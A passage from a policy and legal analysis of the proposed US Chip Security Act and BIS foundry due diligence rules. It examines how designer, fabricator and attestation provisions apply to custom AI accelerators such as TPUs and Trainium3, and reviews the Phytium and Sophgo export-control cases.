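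Network switch chips are excluded too. This matters to Broadcom, which sells both accelerators and switches, and whose TPU racks contain networking equipment. A rack could therefore be a covered computer even though some of its chips would not be covered if Broadcom sold them separately.

### Questions for the whole supply chain

The clause on information does explicitly cover designers. Commerce may keep a record of where covered products are and who uses them, and it can demand information for that record from anyone involved in a product's "design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export, or licensed transfer".

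In the May 2025 bill, only companies with an export licence or other authorisation had to answer such questions. The August draft kept that limit, although it contained the bracketed note "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" By March 2026, the bill also covered companies without licences. CBO treats this as a new federal mandate on companies that take part in producing, selling or transferring AI chips.

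Under the broader power, Commerce would not have to choose one company as the designer of a custom chip. Google and Broadcom both help design the TPU, so Commerce could send questions to both. It could ask Alchip and Amazon about Trainium3, and probably also Synopsys, which designed the circuits for the chip's links. A request to a Taiwanese company with no US licence might be hard to enforce, but Alchip earns most of its revenue in North America, so it would have a strong reason to reply.

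Commerce can ask only for what it needs to maintain the record, and the amendment gives "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms" as an example. That should cover which company signs a location check's firmware. A request for the complete division of labour on a chip that relies on audits would be harder to justify, because an auditor doesn't need to know who drew the layout. A company's duty to answer questions about a mechanism also doesn't require it to provide one.

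### The exemption for fabricators

The May 2025 bill contained no exemption for foundries. One was added in the July draft, clearly to spare TSMC, and is still in the June amendment. Under this exemption, the Act does not direct Commerce to apply the mechanism requirements to a person that fabricates covered products "unless the person also designs the respective covered integrated circuit products".

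The clause does not impose a duty on designers. A company that both designs and fabricates a chip loses the exemption, but another provision would still have to bind it. A company that designs but does not fabricate, such as Broadcom or Alchip, never needed the exemption. Still, the clause is fair evidence that the drafters expected companies other than exporters to comply. Otherwise, they could have exempted foundries outright, whether or not they also designed the chip.

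The 2025 drafts exempted fabricators from "any requirements" of the Act, while the June amendment exempts them only from the "chip security mechanism requirements". TSMC would therefore have to answer Commerce's questions about a chip, which fits the word "manufacture" in the information clause. It is less clear whether TSMC would also have to tell Commerce if a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location. Commerce "may" create such a reporting duty in the final rule, but the amendment does not assign it to anyone. The May 2025 bill assigned it to licence holders.

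The Act does not define "designs", and for a custom chip the word has several plausible meanings. It could cover only the company that sets the architecture, or it could also include whoever writes the RTL or anyone whose engineers draw the layout. A very broad reading would include TSMC, since customers commonly build their chips from the foundry's own libraries of logic cells. That reading would leave the exemption with almost no effect, which is a good reason to reject it.

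Samsung and Intel are better tests because both run foundries for outside customers and also design their own chips. The clause handles them well because the word "respective" ties the exemption to the particular product. Samsung would keep the exemption for a customer's accelerator even though it designs phone processors. Intel would have no exemption for an accelerator it both designed and made.

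The exemption works badly for design services. Suppose a cloud company gave Samsung finished RTL, and Samsung did the layout and made the chip. Samsung would lose the exemption if layout counts as design, but keep it if only architecture and RTL count. Now suppose the same company gave the RTL to Alchip for layout and had TSMC make the chip. TSMC would be exempt under either reading, although the two chips could be nearly identical.

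A broad definition of "designs" would therefore put a foundry at a disadvantage if it offered layout services in-house. The foundry could avoid this by moving its layout engineers into a separate company. Global Unichip, whose largest shareholder is TSMC, is already roughly such a company.

TSMC would probably remain exempt for a chip that Global Unichip designed. A "person" that fabricates a chip loses the exemption only if it also designs that chip, and here two separate companies do the two jobs. TSMC does not count Global Unichip as a subsidiary. The drafters also mentioned subsidiaries in the clause on attestations but not in this exemption, which suggests they did not mean to include related companies here. If Commerce wanted to deny TSMC the exemption because its shareholding gave it real influence over the design, it would need a rule on ownership that the amendment doesn't contain.

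"Fabricates" is undefined as well, which could cause trouble because covered products include whole computers. Celestica, which builds racks for OpenAI's Jalapeño, might argue that it fabricates a computer that others designed. An outside packaging company could argue the same about the finished chip. Exempting Celestica would not seem strange, but the more companies the clause exempts, the fewer remain to provide a mechanism.

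Another problem arises when the exempt company ships the chip. Amazon buys some of its Trainium3 chips directly from TSMC. If TSMC sent them from Taiwan to an Amazon building in Ireland, TSMC might be the re-exporter under the 2018 law, depending on the terms of sale. Commerce would then have to hold Amazon responsible as the buyer or the designer, or accept that nobody had the duty.

The exemption may protect foundries less than they would like. It is a rule of construction, an instruction about how to read the rest of the text. It provides only that the section does not "direct" Commerce to bind fabricators, and another rule in the same list preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. Commerce could argue that Congress did not require a rule binding fabricators but left it free to write one. TSMC would reply that Congress plainly meant to protect foundries. TSMC probably has the better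 argument about this Act, but it could not rely on the clause if Commerce acted under a different law.

### The attestation route

A hyperscaler that runs its own chips may be able to comply without its design partners. One mechanism the June amendment accepts is a periodic attestation that all of a company's covered products are accounted for. The attestation can come from a US-headquartered company, a subsidiary of one, or another company that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce must also find that the US-headquartered company or its subsidiaries have "verifiably" certified their continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal.

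Suppose Google runs 50,000 TPUs in its own data centre in Malaysia. Its staff install the chips, log each one that fails and destroy those they retire. Google could check its inventory every few months and attest that all 50,000 were in the building, under repair or destroyed. It would need good records and guarded doors, but no new firmware or landmark servers. It would not matter whether Broadcom or MediaTek had designed half of the chip.

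The route suits custom chips better than GPUs because a custom chip in its commissioner's own data centre stays with one company for its whole working life. A GPU usually passes from Nvidia through a server maker to a customer, so no single company can vouch for it from manufacture to disposal. The drafters may not have had TPUs in mind, since Microsoft and Amazon also run large numbers of Nvidia GPUs abroad, but the route still suits custom chips better.

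The drafters have tightened the conditions since 2025. The July draft mentioned only "control and operation", and the June amendment adds repair and disposal. Both additions are sensible, because a chip that an engineer has marked as broken is easy to steal. But the company must control repair "to the extent" that it does or directly supervises the work. Read literally, this could excuse it from controlling repairs by outsiders, which is surely the opposite of the intention.

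Attestation works less well when someone else runs the building, as outside partners will under Anthropic Direct. Anthropic could make the attestation because its headquarters are in the United States, but it may not have continuous control. Commerce might accept a cage with its own guards and cameras as continuous control, but it probably should not accept remote access to the machines. The company that owns the racks and leases them to Anthropic would be in a worse position, because owning the racks does not by itself count as operating them.

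Amazon's plan to sell Trainium3 racks from 2027 could require it, as their designer, to help verify where they are. While Amazon keeps the racks, it can attest to their location. If it sells them to a company in Singapore, it no longer controls them. The buyer could attest instead if Commerce considered it reliable, although the condition about control still refers only to US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. Otherwise, the racks would need audits or server pings. Pings require firmware that the buyer cannot write, so Amazon would have to supply it.

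Rehman points out that the mechanisms are alternatives and that Commerce decides which one applies, so Commerce could refuse to accept any company's attestation, including a hyperscaler's. An attestation is weaker evidence than an outside audit because the company is reporting on itself, though a hyperscaler that lied would put its export licences at risk. A shell company that buys a few servers has much less to lose, which is a reasonable argument for treating the two differently.

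### Hardware changes

The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs "physical changes to hardware". The 2025 drafts instead used the phrase "hardware-based" location check. The newer wording is better for regulators because it clearly lets Commerce require a delay check that uses a key in an existing root of trust. Such a check needs no change to the chip but is arguably hardware-based, so Commerce perhaps could not have required it under the earlier wording.

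The limit on physical changes matters if a custom chip has no usable key. Adding a root of trust is clearly a physical change. Writing a key into spare fuses is a harder case, because burning a fuse physically alters the chip, but the drafters probably meant changes to the design. The public does not know which of the hyperscalers' accelerators have unique keys, so it's hard to tell how many could use a location check under this wording.

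The limit is also ambiguous for chips that do not exist yet. An engineer working on a 2030 accelerator could include a key at little cost, without changing any finished hardware. Commerce might say that the limit protects only existing designs. Industry would answer that a required circuit changes the chip the company would otherwise have built.

The limit applies only to location checks. After the first rule, Commerce must study improvements, including ways to prevent tampering, and report within two years of enactment. It then has up to two more years to require the improvements it considers appropriate. Tamper-resistant packaging is hardware, but it does not verify a location, so Commerce could apparently require it. The package designer, which for Trainium3 was Alchip, would have to build it.

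If Congress passed the Act in December 2026, such a requirement might arrive as late as the end of 2030, or never. Under the May 2025 bill, Commerce "shall" require any improvement it finds appropriate, while under the June amendment it "may". Who designed a chip may therefore matter little under the first rule, which audits and attestations could satisfy, and much more under a later one.

Under another clause, the Act does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing. A licence limit that stopped a chip after a set amount of work would almost certainly count as such a mechanism, and a cap on the bandwidth between chips probably would too. The Act is therefore a poor basis for most limits on use, whoever would have to build them. Like the foundry exemption, this clause restricts what the Act orders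 Commerce to do, and Commerce might claim a separate power outside the Act.

### The arguments over the bill

Supporters mostly argue that export controls are of little use if buyers can move the chips afterwards. FDD Action writes that the Chinese Communist Party has repeatedly smuggled or diverted advanced American chips. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said exporters need confidence that chips don't reach the Chinese military. Senator Elizabeth Warren described her version to Eastland as a tag on every chip that leaves the country. The June amendment is considerably looser, since an audit at the destination would satisfy it.

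Supporters also offer the industry the prospect of easier exports in return. Commerce must tell Congress of any changes it recommends to make exports more flexible for countries whose chips have security mechanisms. The sponsors of the May 2025 bill wrote of "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. A hyperscaler with foreign data centres might benefit, especially if it could qualify with attestations. But Commerce does not have to recommend any changes, so easier licences are not yet assured.

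The Semiconductor Industry Association's best-known objection is that chip tracking might not be feasible. In response, supporters can cite the Act's text as well as the private assurances to Foster that Newsroom America reported. Commerce's first rule can require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, and some of the options do not involve tracking by the chip.

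That reply is incomplete for custom chips because Huizenga does not specify for whom a technique must be feasible, and a location check that works on an Nvidia GPU may not work on a TPU. Commerce could address this by using the permission to vary mechanisms by party, requiring server pings where a chip supports them and audits elsewhere. It would then have to make sure that companies did not leave keys out of their chips to get the lighter treatment.

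Another complaint is cost. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the bill could create new compliance costs for Nvidia. CBO's estimate covers only the duty to provide information, which it expects to cost the private sector less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. CBO left out the mechanisms themselves because a condition on an export licence does not legally count as a mandate, so its estimate is not evidence that audits or firmware would be cheap.

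Critics also worry that buyers will turn to foreign chips without tracking. Huizenga responds with a waiver, but Commerce would find it hard to use. It would have to conclude that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its existing powers are not enough to deal with the foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. The worry is less serious for custom chips, because a cloud company that uses its own accelerators is not competing with a foreign supplier for that order.

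Rehman argues instead that the bill is too weak. The audits are "periodic", so a company that knew the date could move its missing chips back into place, or borrow some. Rehman would prefer random or very short-notice inspections. Rehman claims no legal training, but the criticism is sound. The word "periodic" allows surprise visits, so Commerce could fix this in its rule.

Rehman also objects that the record of chips and their users is optional. This may be the most important weakness on the list for custom chips. When a TPU passes from Broadcom to a finance company and then to a tenant in someone else's building, a record would show who held it at each stage. Without one, Commerce would have to reconstruct that history after a chip had disappeared, with few staff to do it. CBO expects the Act to require ten more employees, who would have to finish the regulations, process licences, look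 for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress.

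## What US export rules already mean by a chip designer

Commerce would probably look first at one of its existing rules to decide what "designs" means in the Chip Security Act. Since January 2025, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain most US export controls on commercial goods, have treated an advanced chip differently depending on who designed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this distinction in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. The rule named 33 trusted designers and gave others a way to qualify, but it did not define "designer".

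BIS wrote the rule because foundries could not easily check what their customers told them. A customer could claim that its chip was too weak to need an export licence, and its contract might forbid the foundry from analysing the design file. A customer could also have one company make a modest die and another combine it into a much stronger product. The rule followed reports that chips TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese company, had ended up in a Huawei processor.

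### How the presumption works

The export classification 3A090.a covers chips above certain performance limits. BIS measures total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps in trillions per second, and the bit length is that of the numbers it multiplies. A chip that performs 150 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, which is exactly the limit. A lower limit of 1,600 applies to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The classification lists tensor processing units and ASICs by name, so custom chips are plainly covered.

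When a foundry or OSAT wants to export, re-export or transfer an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", it must presume that the chip is over the limit in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The term covers logic chips "produced using the '16/14 nanometer node' or below" and any others with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the wafer's surface, so it includes ordinary phone processors.

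The EAR's term for a foundry is "front-end fabricator", which BIS defines as "the company that provides front-end fabrication services to produce an integrated circuit". "Front-end" here means work on the wafer, not front-end design. An OSAT provides "third-party manufacturing and testing services to semiconductor businesses".

The January 2025 rule gave foundries and OSATs three ways to overcome the presumption.

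| Who vouches for the chip | What it must attest |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | Performance figures that put the chip below the 3A090.a limits |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | Fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package, or somewhat more if the package has no high-bandwidth memory |
| An approved OSAT that packages the chip | The same transistor limits |

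The higher limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory is 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The January text gives no figure for 2028, presumably by mistake.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If the process fits 150 million and the die measures 180 square millimetres, the estimate is 27 billion, which is under the limit. Two of these dies in one package would total 54 billion, which is why BIS wants the count to come from whoever packages them.

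This method can overstate the true number, so in close cases the foundry may count transistors in the layout file instead. Even that count can be too high. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) asked BIS to leave out "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only keep the wafer's surface even during manufacture. It also complained that an OSAT had to attest to the finished package before the foundry could send it the wafer. At that point, the OSAT can describe only the package it plans to make.

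None of the three ways helps with a real AI accelerator. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 Nvidia H100s, or 16,000 TPP each. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by Epoch AI's estimate, so its TPP would be roughly 37,000, nearly eight times the limit. Google could not honestly attest that such a chip falls outside 3A090.a, however much BIS trusts the company.

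The designer's status then affects whether the foundry needs a licence for these chips. An exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets companies ship 3A090.a chips for development, production or storage without an individual licence. The recipient must be a private company with no headquarters, ultimate parent or delivery address in Macau or an embargoed country. Under the January 2025 rule, the chips qualify only "if designed by an approved or authorized integrated circuit designer".

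### Approved and authorized designers

Approved designers are companies that BIS has vetted and listed. The first list included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as the design partners Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. It also included less obvious companies, such as Boeing and the payments company Block. Alchip and Global Unichip were not on it, though either may have joined since.

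A company that wants to join must describe to BIS its ownership, its business and the advanced chips it expects to design, package or test. It must also agree to keep records and let US officials inspect its sites. A committee from several agencies then considers, among other things, the company's record on export controls and its ability to prevent diversion. A company from almost any country can apply, but not if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country.

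Authorized designers qualify without this vetting. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of members of international export-control regimes. Neither they nor their ultimate parent can be located in Macau or an embargoed country. They must also agree to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) always meant this status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers would originally have had to apply for approval to be authorized. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. BIS expected the extra time to lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

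After that date, authorized status ends 180 days after the company applies. If the November 2026 rule doesn't change the date, a company that applied on the last day of 2026 would keep the status until about the end of June 2027. Read literally, the clause puts early applicants at a disadvantage, because a company that applied in May 2026 would have used up its 180 days before the new period began. BIS seems to count the 180 days from the end of December in its summary of the extension, which would be fairer.

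The foundry must file a quarterly report on the 3A090.a chips it sells to authorized designers, and on any chips it presumes to be in that class. The report lists the products, the quantities and the "Designer of the integrated circuit". The foundry also attaches a know-your-customer form with 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer lacks a website, shares an address with a military facility or is overpaying. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain counts as a red flag, and the foundry must investigate further before it goes ahead. Sales to approved designers need no such reports.

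### What changed in November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals mainly with Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes that purpose and does not mention designers. But the rule also changes the position of designers, foundries and OSATs, as law firms soon told their clients.

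Foundries and OSATs now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whether they lose these options depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The Vanguard USA says the affected designers are those in "licensed destinations", meaning countries to which advanced chips need a licence. The change must affect the two transistor-count routes, since the remaining route was never open to these designers. A Chinese-owned designer may no longer be able to rely on a chip's low transistor count.

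The rule also imposes a worldwide licence requirement on foundries and OSATs for certain 3A090.a chips whose designer has neither status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The firm warns that designers headquartered in places outside Taiwan and the two country groups, "notably including Israel", cannot be authorized and, unless BIS has approved them, face immediate disruption.

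BIS introduced the limit by headquarters in January 2025, but its consequence seems to have changed since then. The January rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, issued a few days earlier. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. For the next 18 months, it required licences mainly for about 40 countries and for companies with Chinese or similar parents, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). An Israeli designer in neither group could probably carry on much as before. In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but gave foundries and OSATs a worldwide requirement of their own.

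Morrison Foerster notes that the exception for manufacturing is still in place. BIS removed a broader exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which had also depended on the designer's status.

### Architecture, layout or purchase order

When a design partner orders a chip from TSMC for a cloud company, the "designer" could be the company that set the architecture, the one that drew the layout, or the one named on the purchase order. Parts of the rule support each reading.

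The way the rule works gives the most support to identifying the designer by the purchase order. BIS says the changes mostly concern a foundry that wants to export a chip "to a chip designer or 'OSAT' company". This wording implies that the designer is the customer. The quarterly report covers chips "sold" to the authorized designer. Lawyers have read the rule this way too. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes foundries that want to export "to" authorized designers, and a JD Supra note with the same title (2025) describes the first way to overcome the presumption as an export "to" an approved or authorized designer.

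In the regulation itself, however, that first way depends on "the designer of" the chip, regardless of who receives it. The quarterly report also has separate entries for the chip's designer and the authorized designer that bought it, which would be redundant if they were always the same company. And a foundry may not simply accept the word of an "end user or other party to the transaction". That restriction would matter much less if placing an order were enough to make a company the designer.

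BIS's reasoning favours treating the company that decided the chip's logic as its designer. In explaining who can join the approved list, BIS writes that companies cannot attest to the specifications of chips they had no part in designing, assembling, testing or packaging. Google knows how many arithmetic units a TPU has because its engineers chose the number. But a layout partner such as Broadcom also knows a good deal, including how fast the finished circuits can run, so this reasoning doesn't rule out Broadcom as a designer.

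Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek all sell their own chips, so their presence on the approved list doesn't settle whether layout counts as design. Alchip doesn't sell its own chips, so if BIS approved it as a designer, that would be fairly strong evidence that work for other companies counts as design.

The manufacturing exception applies to chips designed by "an" approved or authorized designer, so one qualifying company may be enough when several share the work. That reading would help hyperscalers, but it would leave a large gap, because a Chinese company could set a chip's architecture, hire a Taiwanese design house for the layout and rely on the design house's status. A separate control requires a licence for chips exported "for" a company headquartered in China, and according to Holland & Knight, BIS reads this to include indirect purchases. But TSMC could comply only if it knew who was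 behind the order.

I think "designer" is best read as the company that decided the logic, since that reading comes closest to BIS's purpose of preventing false orders. It is also the least convenient reading for TSMC, which may have no contract with that company. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to quickly publish answers to common questions about the rule. None of its seven comments on the foundry provisions mentions the problem of a shared design, perhaps because its members were more worried about routine shipments. Anyone who wants BIS to address the problem can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

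TSMC can avoid deciding which company counts as the designer of the TPUs that Broadcom supplies, because every candidate is on the approved list. Every other chip in the table has at least one candidate that is not on the list. The table uses the original list and the division of work that company records and analysts describe.

| Chip | Architecture | Layout | Purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU supplied by Broadcom | Alphabet: approved | Broadcom: approved | Broadcom: approved |
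| Trainium3, Amazon's masks | Amazon: approved | Alchip: could be authorized | Amazon: approved |
| Trainium3, Alchip's masks | Amazon: approved | Alchip: could be authorized | Alchip: could be authorized |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI: not on the list | Broadcom: approved | Probably Broadcom: approved |
| Maia, if Global Unichip does the layout | Microsoft: approved | Global Unichip: could be authorized | Unclear |

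OpenAI's chip is unusual because its partner, Broadcom, has a better status under the export rules than OpenAI does. OpenAI could presumably qualify as an authorized designer or apply for approval. Until then, TSMC would have a reason to treat Broadcom as the designer, even though OpenAI claims the design as its own.

### Trainium3 ordered through Alchip

The choice of reading matters for chips such as Trainium3, on which Amazon, a US hyperscaler, works with the Taiwanese company Alchip. If Amazon is the designer, TSMC does not have to file a quarterly report for the chips that Alchip orders. TSMC can also use the manufacturing exception when it delivers them to Alchip, provided Alchip meets the conditions for recipients.

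Suppose instead that the designer is Alchip, because it drew the layout or placed the order. Alchip has its headquarters in Taipei, so it can be authorized if it agrees to supply the information. TSMC must then report the sales and fill in the form, which includes stating whether documents such as invoices name parties other than the designer. If Amazon's name appears on them, TSMC must answer yes and explain an ordinary turnkey contract as a possible red flag. The form also covers headquarters in embargoed countries anywhere in the company's corporate hierarchy, including subsidiaries. Alchip still does some business in China, so a Chinese subsidiary would need explaining too.

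These are nuisances, but it could be serious if Alchip's authorized status expires. Unless BIS approves Alchip before its 180 days run out, TSMC would need a licence to deliver chips to Alchip, even though it could deliver the same chips without one if Amazon were the designer. Amazon could respond by ordering more chips from its own set of masks. This would work if the purchase order determines who the designer is, but not if the layout does, because Alchip did the layout for both sets of masks.

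Where a chip is shipped can matter as much as who designed it. The presumption applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If TSMC ships chips from Taiwan straight to an Amazon building in Virginia, that is arguably none of these. If TSMC delivers the same chips to Alchip in Taiwan, that is probably a transfer within a foreign country. Turnkey supply can therefore bring a chip under the rule even if the chip ends up in the United States.

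### Annapurna and its ultimate parent

The approved list names Amazon.com, Inc., but the engineers who design Trainium work for its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. Annapurna began as an Israeli start-up, so the difference could matter.

To be authorized, a designer must itself have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of the two country groups. An ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country disqualifies it, but a parent in the right country does not clearly qualify it. If Annapurna were a separate designer with its headquarters in Israel, it would fail the headquarters test even though its parent, Amazon, is American. An Israeli company's subsidiary with its headquarters in Taiwan would pass.

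Annapurna could still share Amazon's approved status. In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to confirm that wholly owned subsidiaries of approved US companies are also approved, wherever they are. It noted that BIS had not specified this for OSATs, and argued that the parent is responsible for the subsidiary's checks anyway.

In practice, BIS very likely treats Amazon and Annapurna as one designer. Applicants for approval must describe their subsidiaries and list all their locations, which would be strange if each subsidiary had to apply separately. But a cautious lawyer would want BIS to confirm this in writing, particularly now that Annapurna belongs to a separate organisation within Amazon.

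### A designer with headquarters in Israel

An independent Israeli company has no approved parent to rely on. Suppose it designs an accelerator for running trained models, with 80 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, and orders it from TSMC. The company's headquarters doesn't qualify it for authorization. The chip has far too many transistors for the other two routes, and it falls under 3A090.a in any case. Unless BIS has approved the company, TSMC needs a licence to send it the chips.

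The company can apply for approval, since Israel is not under a US arms embargo. While it waits, it doesn't get the 180 days of authorized status that a Taiwanese or Dutch applicant would. That delay could be very expensive for a start-up with one product. TSMC can apply for a licence in the meantime, but the start-up then depends on TSMC to make its case.

Hiring Alchip to do the layout and place the order would solve the problem if "designer" meant the layout company or the buyer, and Alchip were authorized or approved. If "designer" means the company that decided the logic, the designer is still Israeli, and TSMC could violate the EAR by relying on Alchip's status when it ships the chips. TSMC would probably ask BIS before shipping.

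A smaller Israeli chip, with 20 billion transistors in its package, is below the January 2025 limit. TSMC or an approved OSAT could attest to the count, provided the November rule still allows designers in Israel to use that route.

### Why the duty is on the foundry

Although much depends on the designer, the presumption "does not apply to any entity other than" the foundry or OSAT. If Alchip told TSMC that a chip was less powerful than it was, Alchip might have violated other parts of the EAR, but TSMC must apply for the licence.

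BIS gives practical reasons for this. Very few foundries can make 3A090.a chips, while many more companies design them, so reports from foundries are easier to collect. A foundry also knows which process it used and can work out the transistor count with the packaging company. BIS considers these facts more reliable than a performance figure from the customer.

US jurisdiction probably matters too. The EAR cover many chips made abroad because the factories use American technology, and BIS notes that advanced chips are extremely hard to make without it. TSMC can't easily give up American tools, so it has a strong reason to follow the rule even when it sells a chip to a company with no US business.

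This arrangement works for a rule about who may receive chips, because a foundry can refuse to ship them. It works less well for requiring a governance feature, because TSMC cannot design a root of trust into a customer's layout. The Chip Security Act's fabricator exemption reflects that limit. BIS could still use the arrangement to require the feature by making approved status depend on a promise to include it, so that TSMC would only have to check the list. For the TPU, BIS would have to decide whether to require that promise from Google, Broadcom or both.

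## What two enforcement cases show

No company has paid a penalty for leaving a governance feature out of an AI chip, because US law has never required such a feature. The nearest precedents are export-control cases about who a chip's customer was or what the customer wanted it for. In two of them, a Chinese company obtained advanced chips from TSMC. In the first, Alchip was the intermediary between the customer and TSMC. The second led BIS to write the foundry due diligence rule.

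### Phytium and Alchip

Alchip had been designing chips for Phytium, a processor company in Tianjin, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. Alchip also bought the chips from TSMC and supplied them to Phytium, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Sanctions Chinese Supercomputer Firm After Report Claimed It Supplied TSMC’s Chips*, which cites the Washington Post. This was turnkey supply, much like Alchip's later work on some of Amazon's Trainium3 chips. It is unclear how much of the design Alchip did. Since Phytium developed processors itself, Alchip probably did the layout and perhaps a little more.

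On 8 April 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2021) put Phytium on the Entity List, along with four national supercomputing centres and two other Chinese chip organisations. Companies need a licence to send a listed organisation anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), the US Department of Commerce cited their support for China's military modernisation as a reason for the listing. BIS also set a "presumption of denial" in its notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), meaning it would normally refuse a licence.

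Alchip announced on 13 April that it had stopped shipments to Phytium and suspended all planned production for it. Phytium had provided about 39% of Alchip's revenue in 2020, and Alchip warned that the halt could lower its 2021 revenue by up to 25%, the Taipei Times reported. The projected loss was smaller than Phytium's 2020 share presumably because Alchip had already delivered some of the 2021 orders and its other business was growing.

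Investors reacted more sharply than the forecast seemed to justify. Alchip's shares fell 34.26% in four sessions, from about NT$900 to NT$593, according to the Taipei Times. The fall was so steep that Alchip had to file its latest results with the stock-exchange regulator. Net profit in March was up 86% from a year earlier, so only the company's prospects had been damaged.

Alchip stopped shipping before it knew whether the law required it to. It was still collecting documents for its US lawyers to determine whether the EAR covered the products, according to The Business Standard's *Taiwan says its chip firms will adhere to new US rules*. If the EAR did cover them, Alchip planned to get a permit, though BIS would very likely have refused. Alchip could have kept some revenue by shipping until the lawyers had finished, but it would have risked a violation, which could seriously harm a design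 house that needs American design software.

TSMC also suspended new orders from Phytium, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Feng and Pan (2021) in the South China Morning Post. TSMC said only that it would follow export-control rules, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Enforcement of US Supercomputer Sanctions... TSMC Halts Supply to Phytium*. Phytium then had to rely on its stockpile of 7-nanometre chips. It couldn't easily turn to SMIC, the main Chinese foundry, which was already avoiding blacklisted Chinese companies because it feared further sanctions.

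Alchip knew that Phytium was its customer. Its chief financial officer, Daniel Wang, told the Washington Post that Phytium had signed an agreement stating that its products were not for military use. It is unclear whether Alchip did anything to check this. The signed agreement is weak evidence, since a company that supplied the military would also have reason to sign it. TSMC denied supplying products for the Chinese military. It could evidently tell which of Alchip's orders were for Phytium, because it suspended them.

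BIS listed Phytium but neither Alchip nor TSMC, and none of these reports describes a charge or fine against Alchip. There was no obvious basis for one, because the listing restricted only what companies could ship from then on, and Alchip had stopped within days. Amazon has since bought chips and shares from Alchip, which suggests but doesn't prove that no serious penalty followed.

### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

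Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and US export controls bar TSMC from making chips for it. In 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, citing Reuters, reports that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company.

In October 2024, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of customer chip "might have been diverted" to a restricted company or built into that company's product, according to its annual report for 2025. It also suspended shipments to Sophgo. That month, the news site The Information reported that the US Department of Commerce was investigating TSMC. TSMC responded publicly that it was a law-abiding company with a robust system for export compliance, according to the Taipei Times.

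The best-known estimate of the scale is nearly 3 million chips, which Lennart Heim, then at RAND, gave to Reuters for *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip found in Huawei*. In later official letters, the House Select Committee on China (2025) repeats "nearly three million", and Elizabeth Warren writes of "potentially millions" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Both letters cite the Reuters report, so they are not separate estimates and only weakly confirm Heim's figure, though its order of magnitude is probably right.

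Huawei used TSMC's silicon in more than one product. According to the House committee, TechInsights found in October 2025 that TSMC had also made critical components of the newer Ascend 910C. Even after TSMC stopped a shipment in 2024, Huawei could therefore keep building processors from dies it already had.

### Who designed the die

Reuters calls Sophgo "the design company". TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo after sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC, and that Sophgo passed them on. If this is correct, Huawei designed the logic, and Sophgo was the designer only on the purchase order. A rule that accepted the buyer as the designer would then have allowed a transaction it was meant to stop.

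Huawei and Sophgo dispute this account. According to PhoneArena, a rather weak source for this, Huawei says it has received no chips from TSMC since the 2020 export rules took effect, and Sophgo denies any direct or indirect business with Huawei. The match between the two dies is strong evidence that Sophgo's order and Huawei's processor were connected, but weaker evidence of how the design or the dies passed between them.

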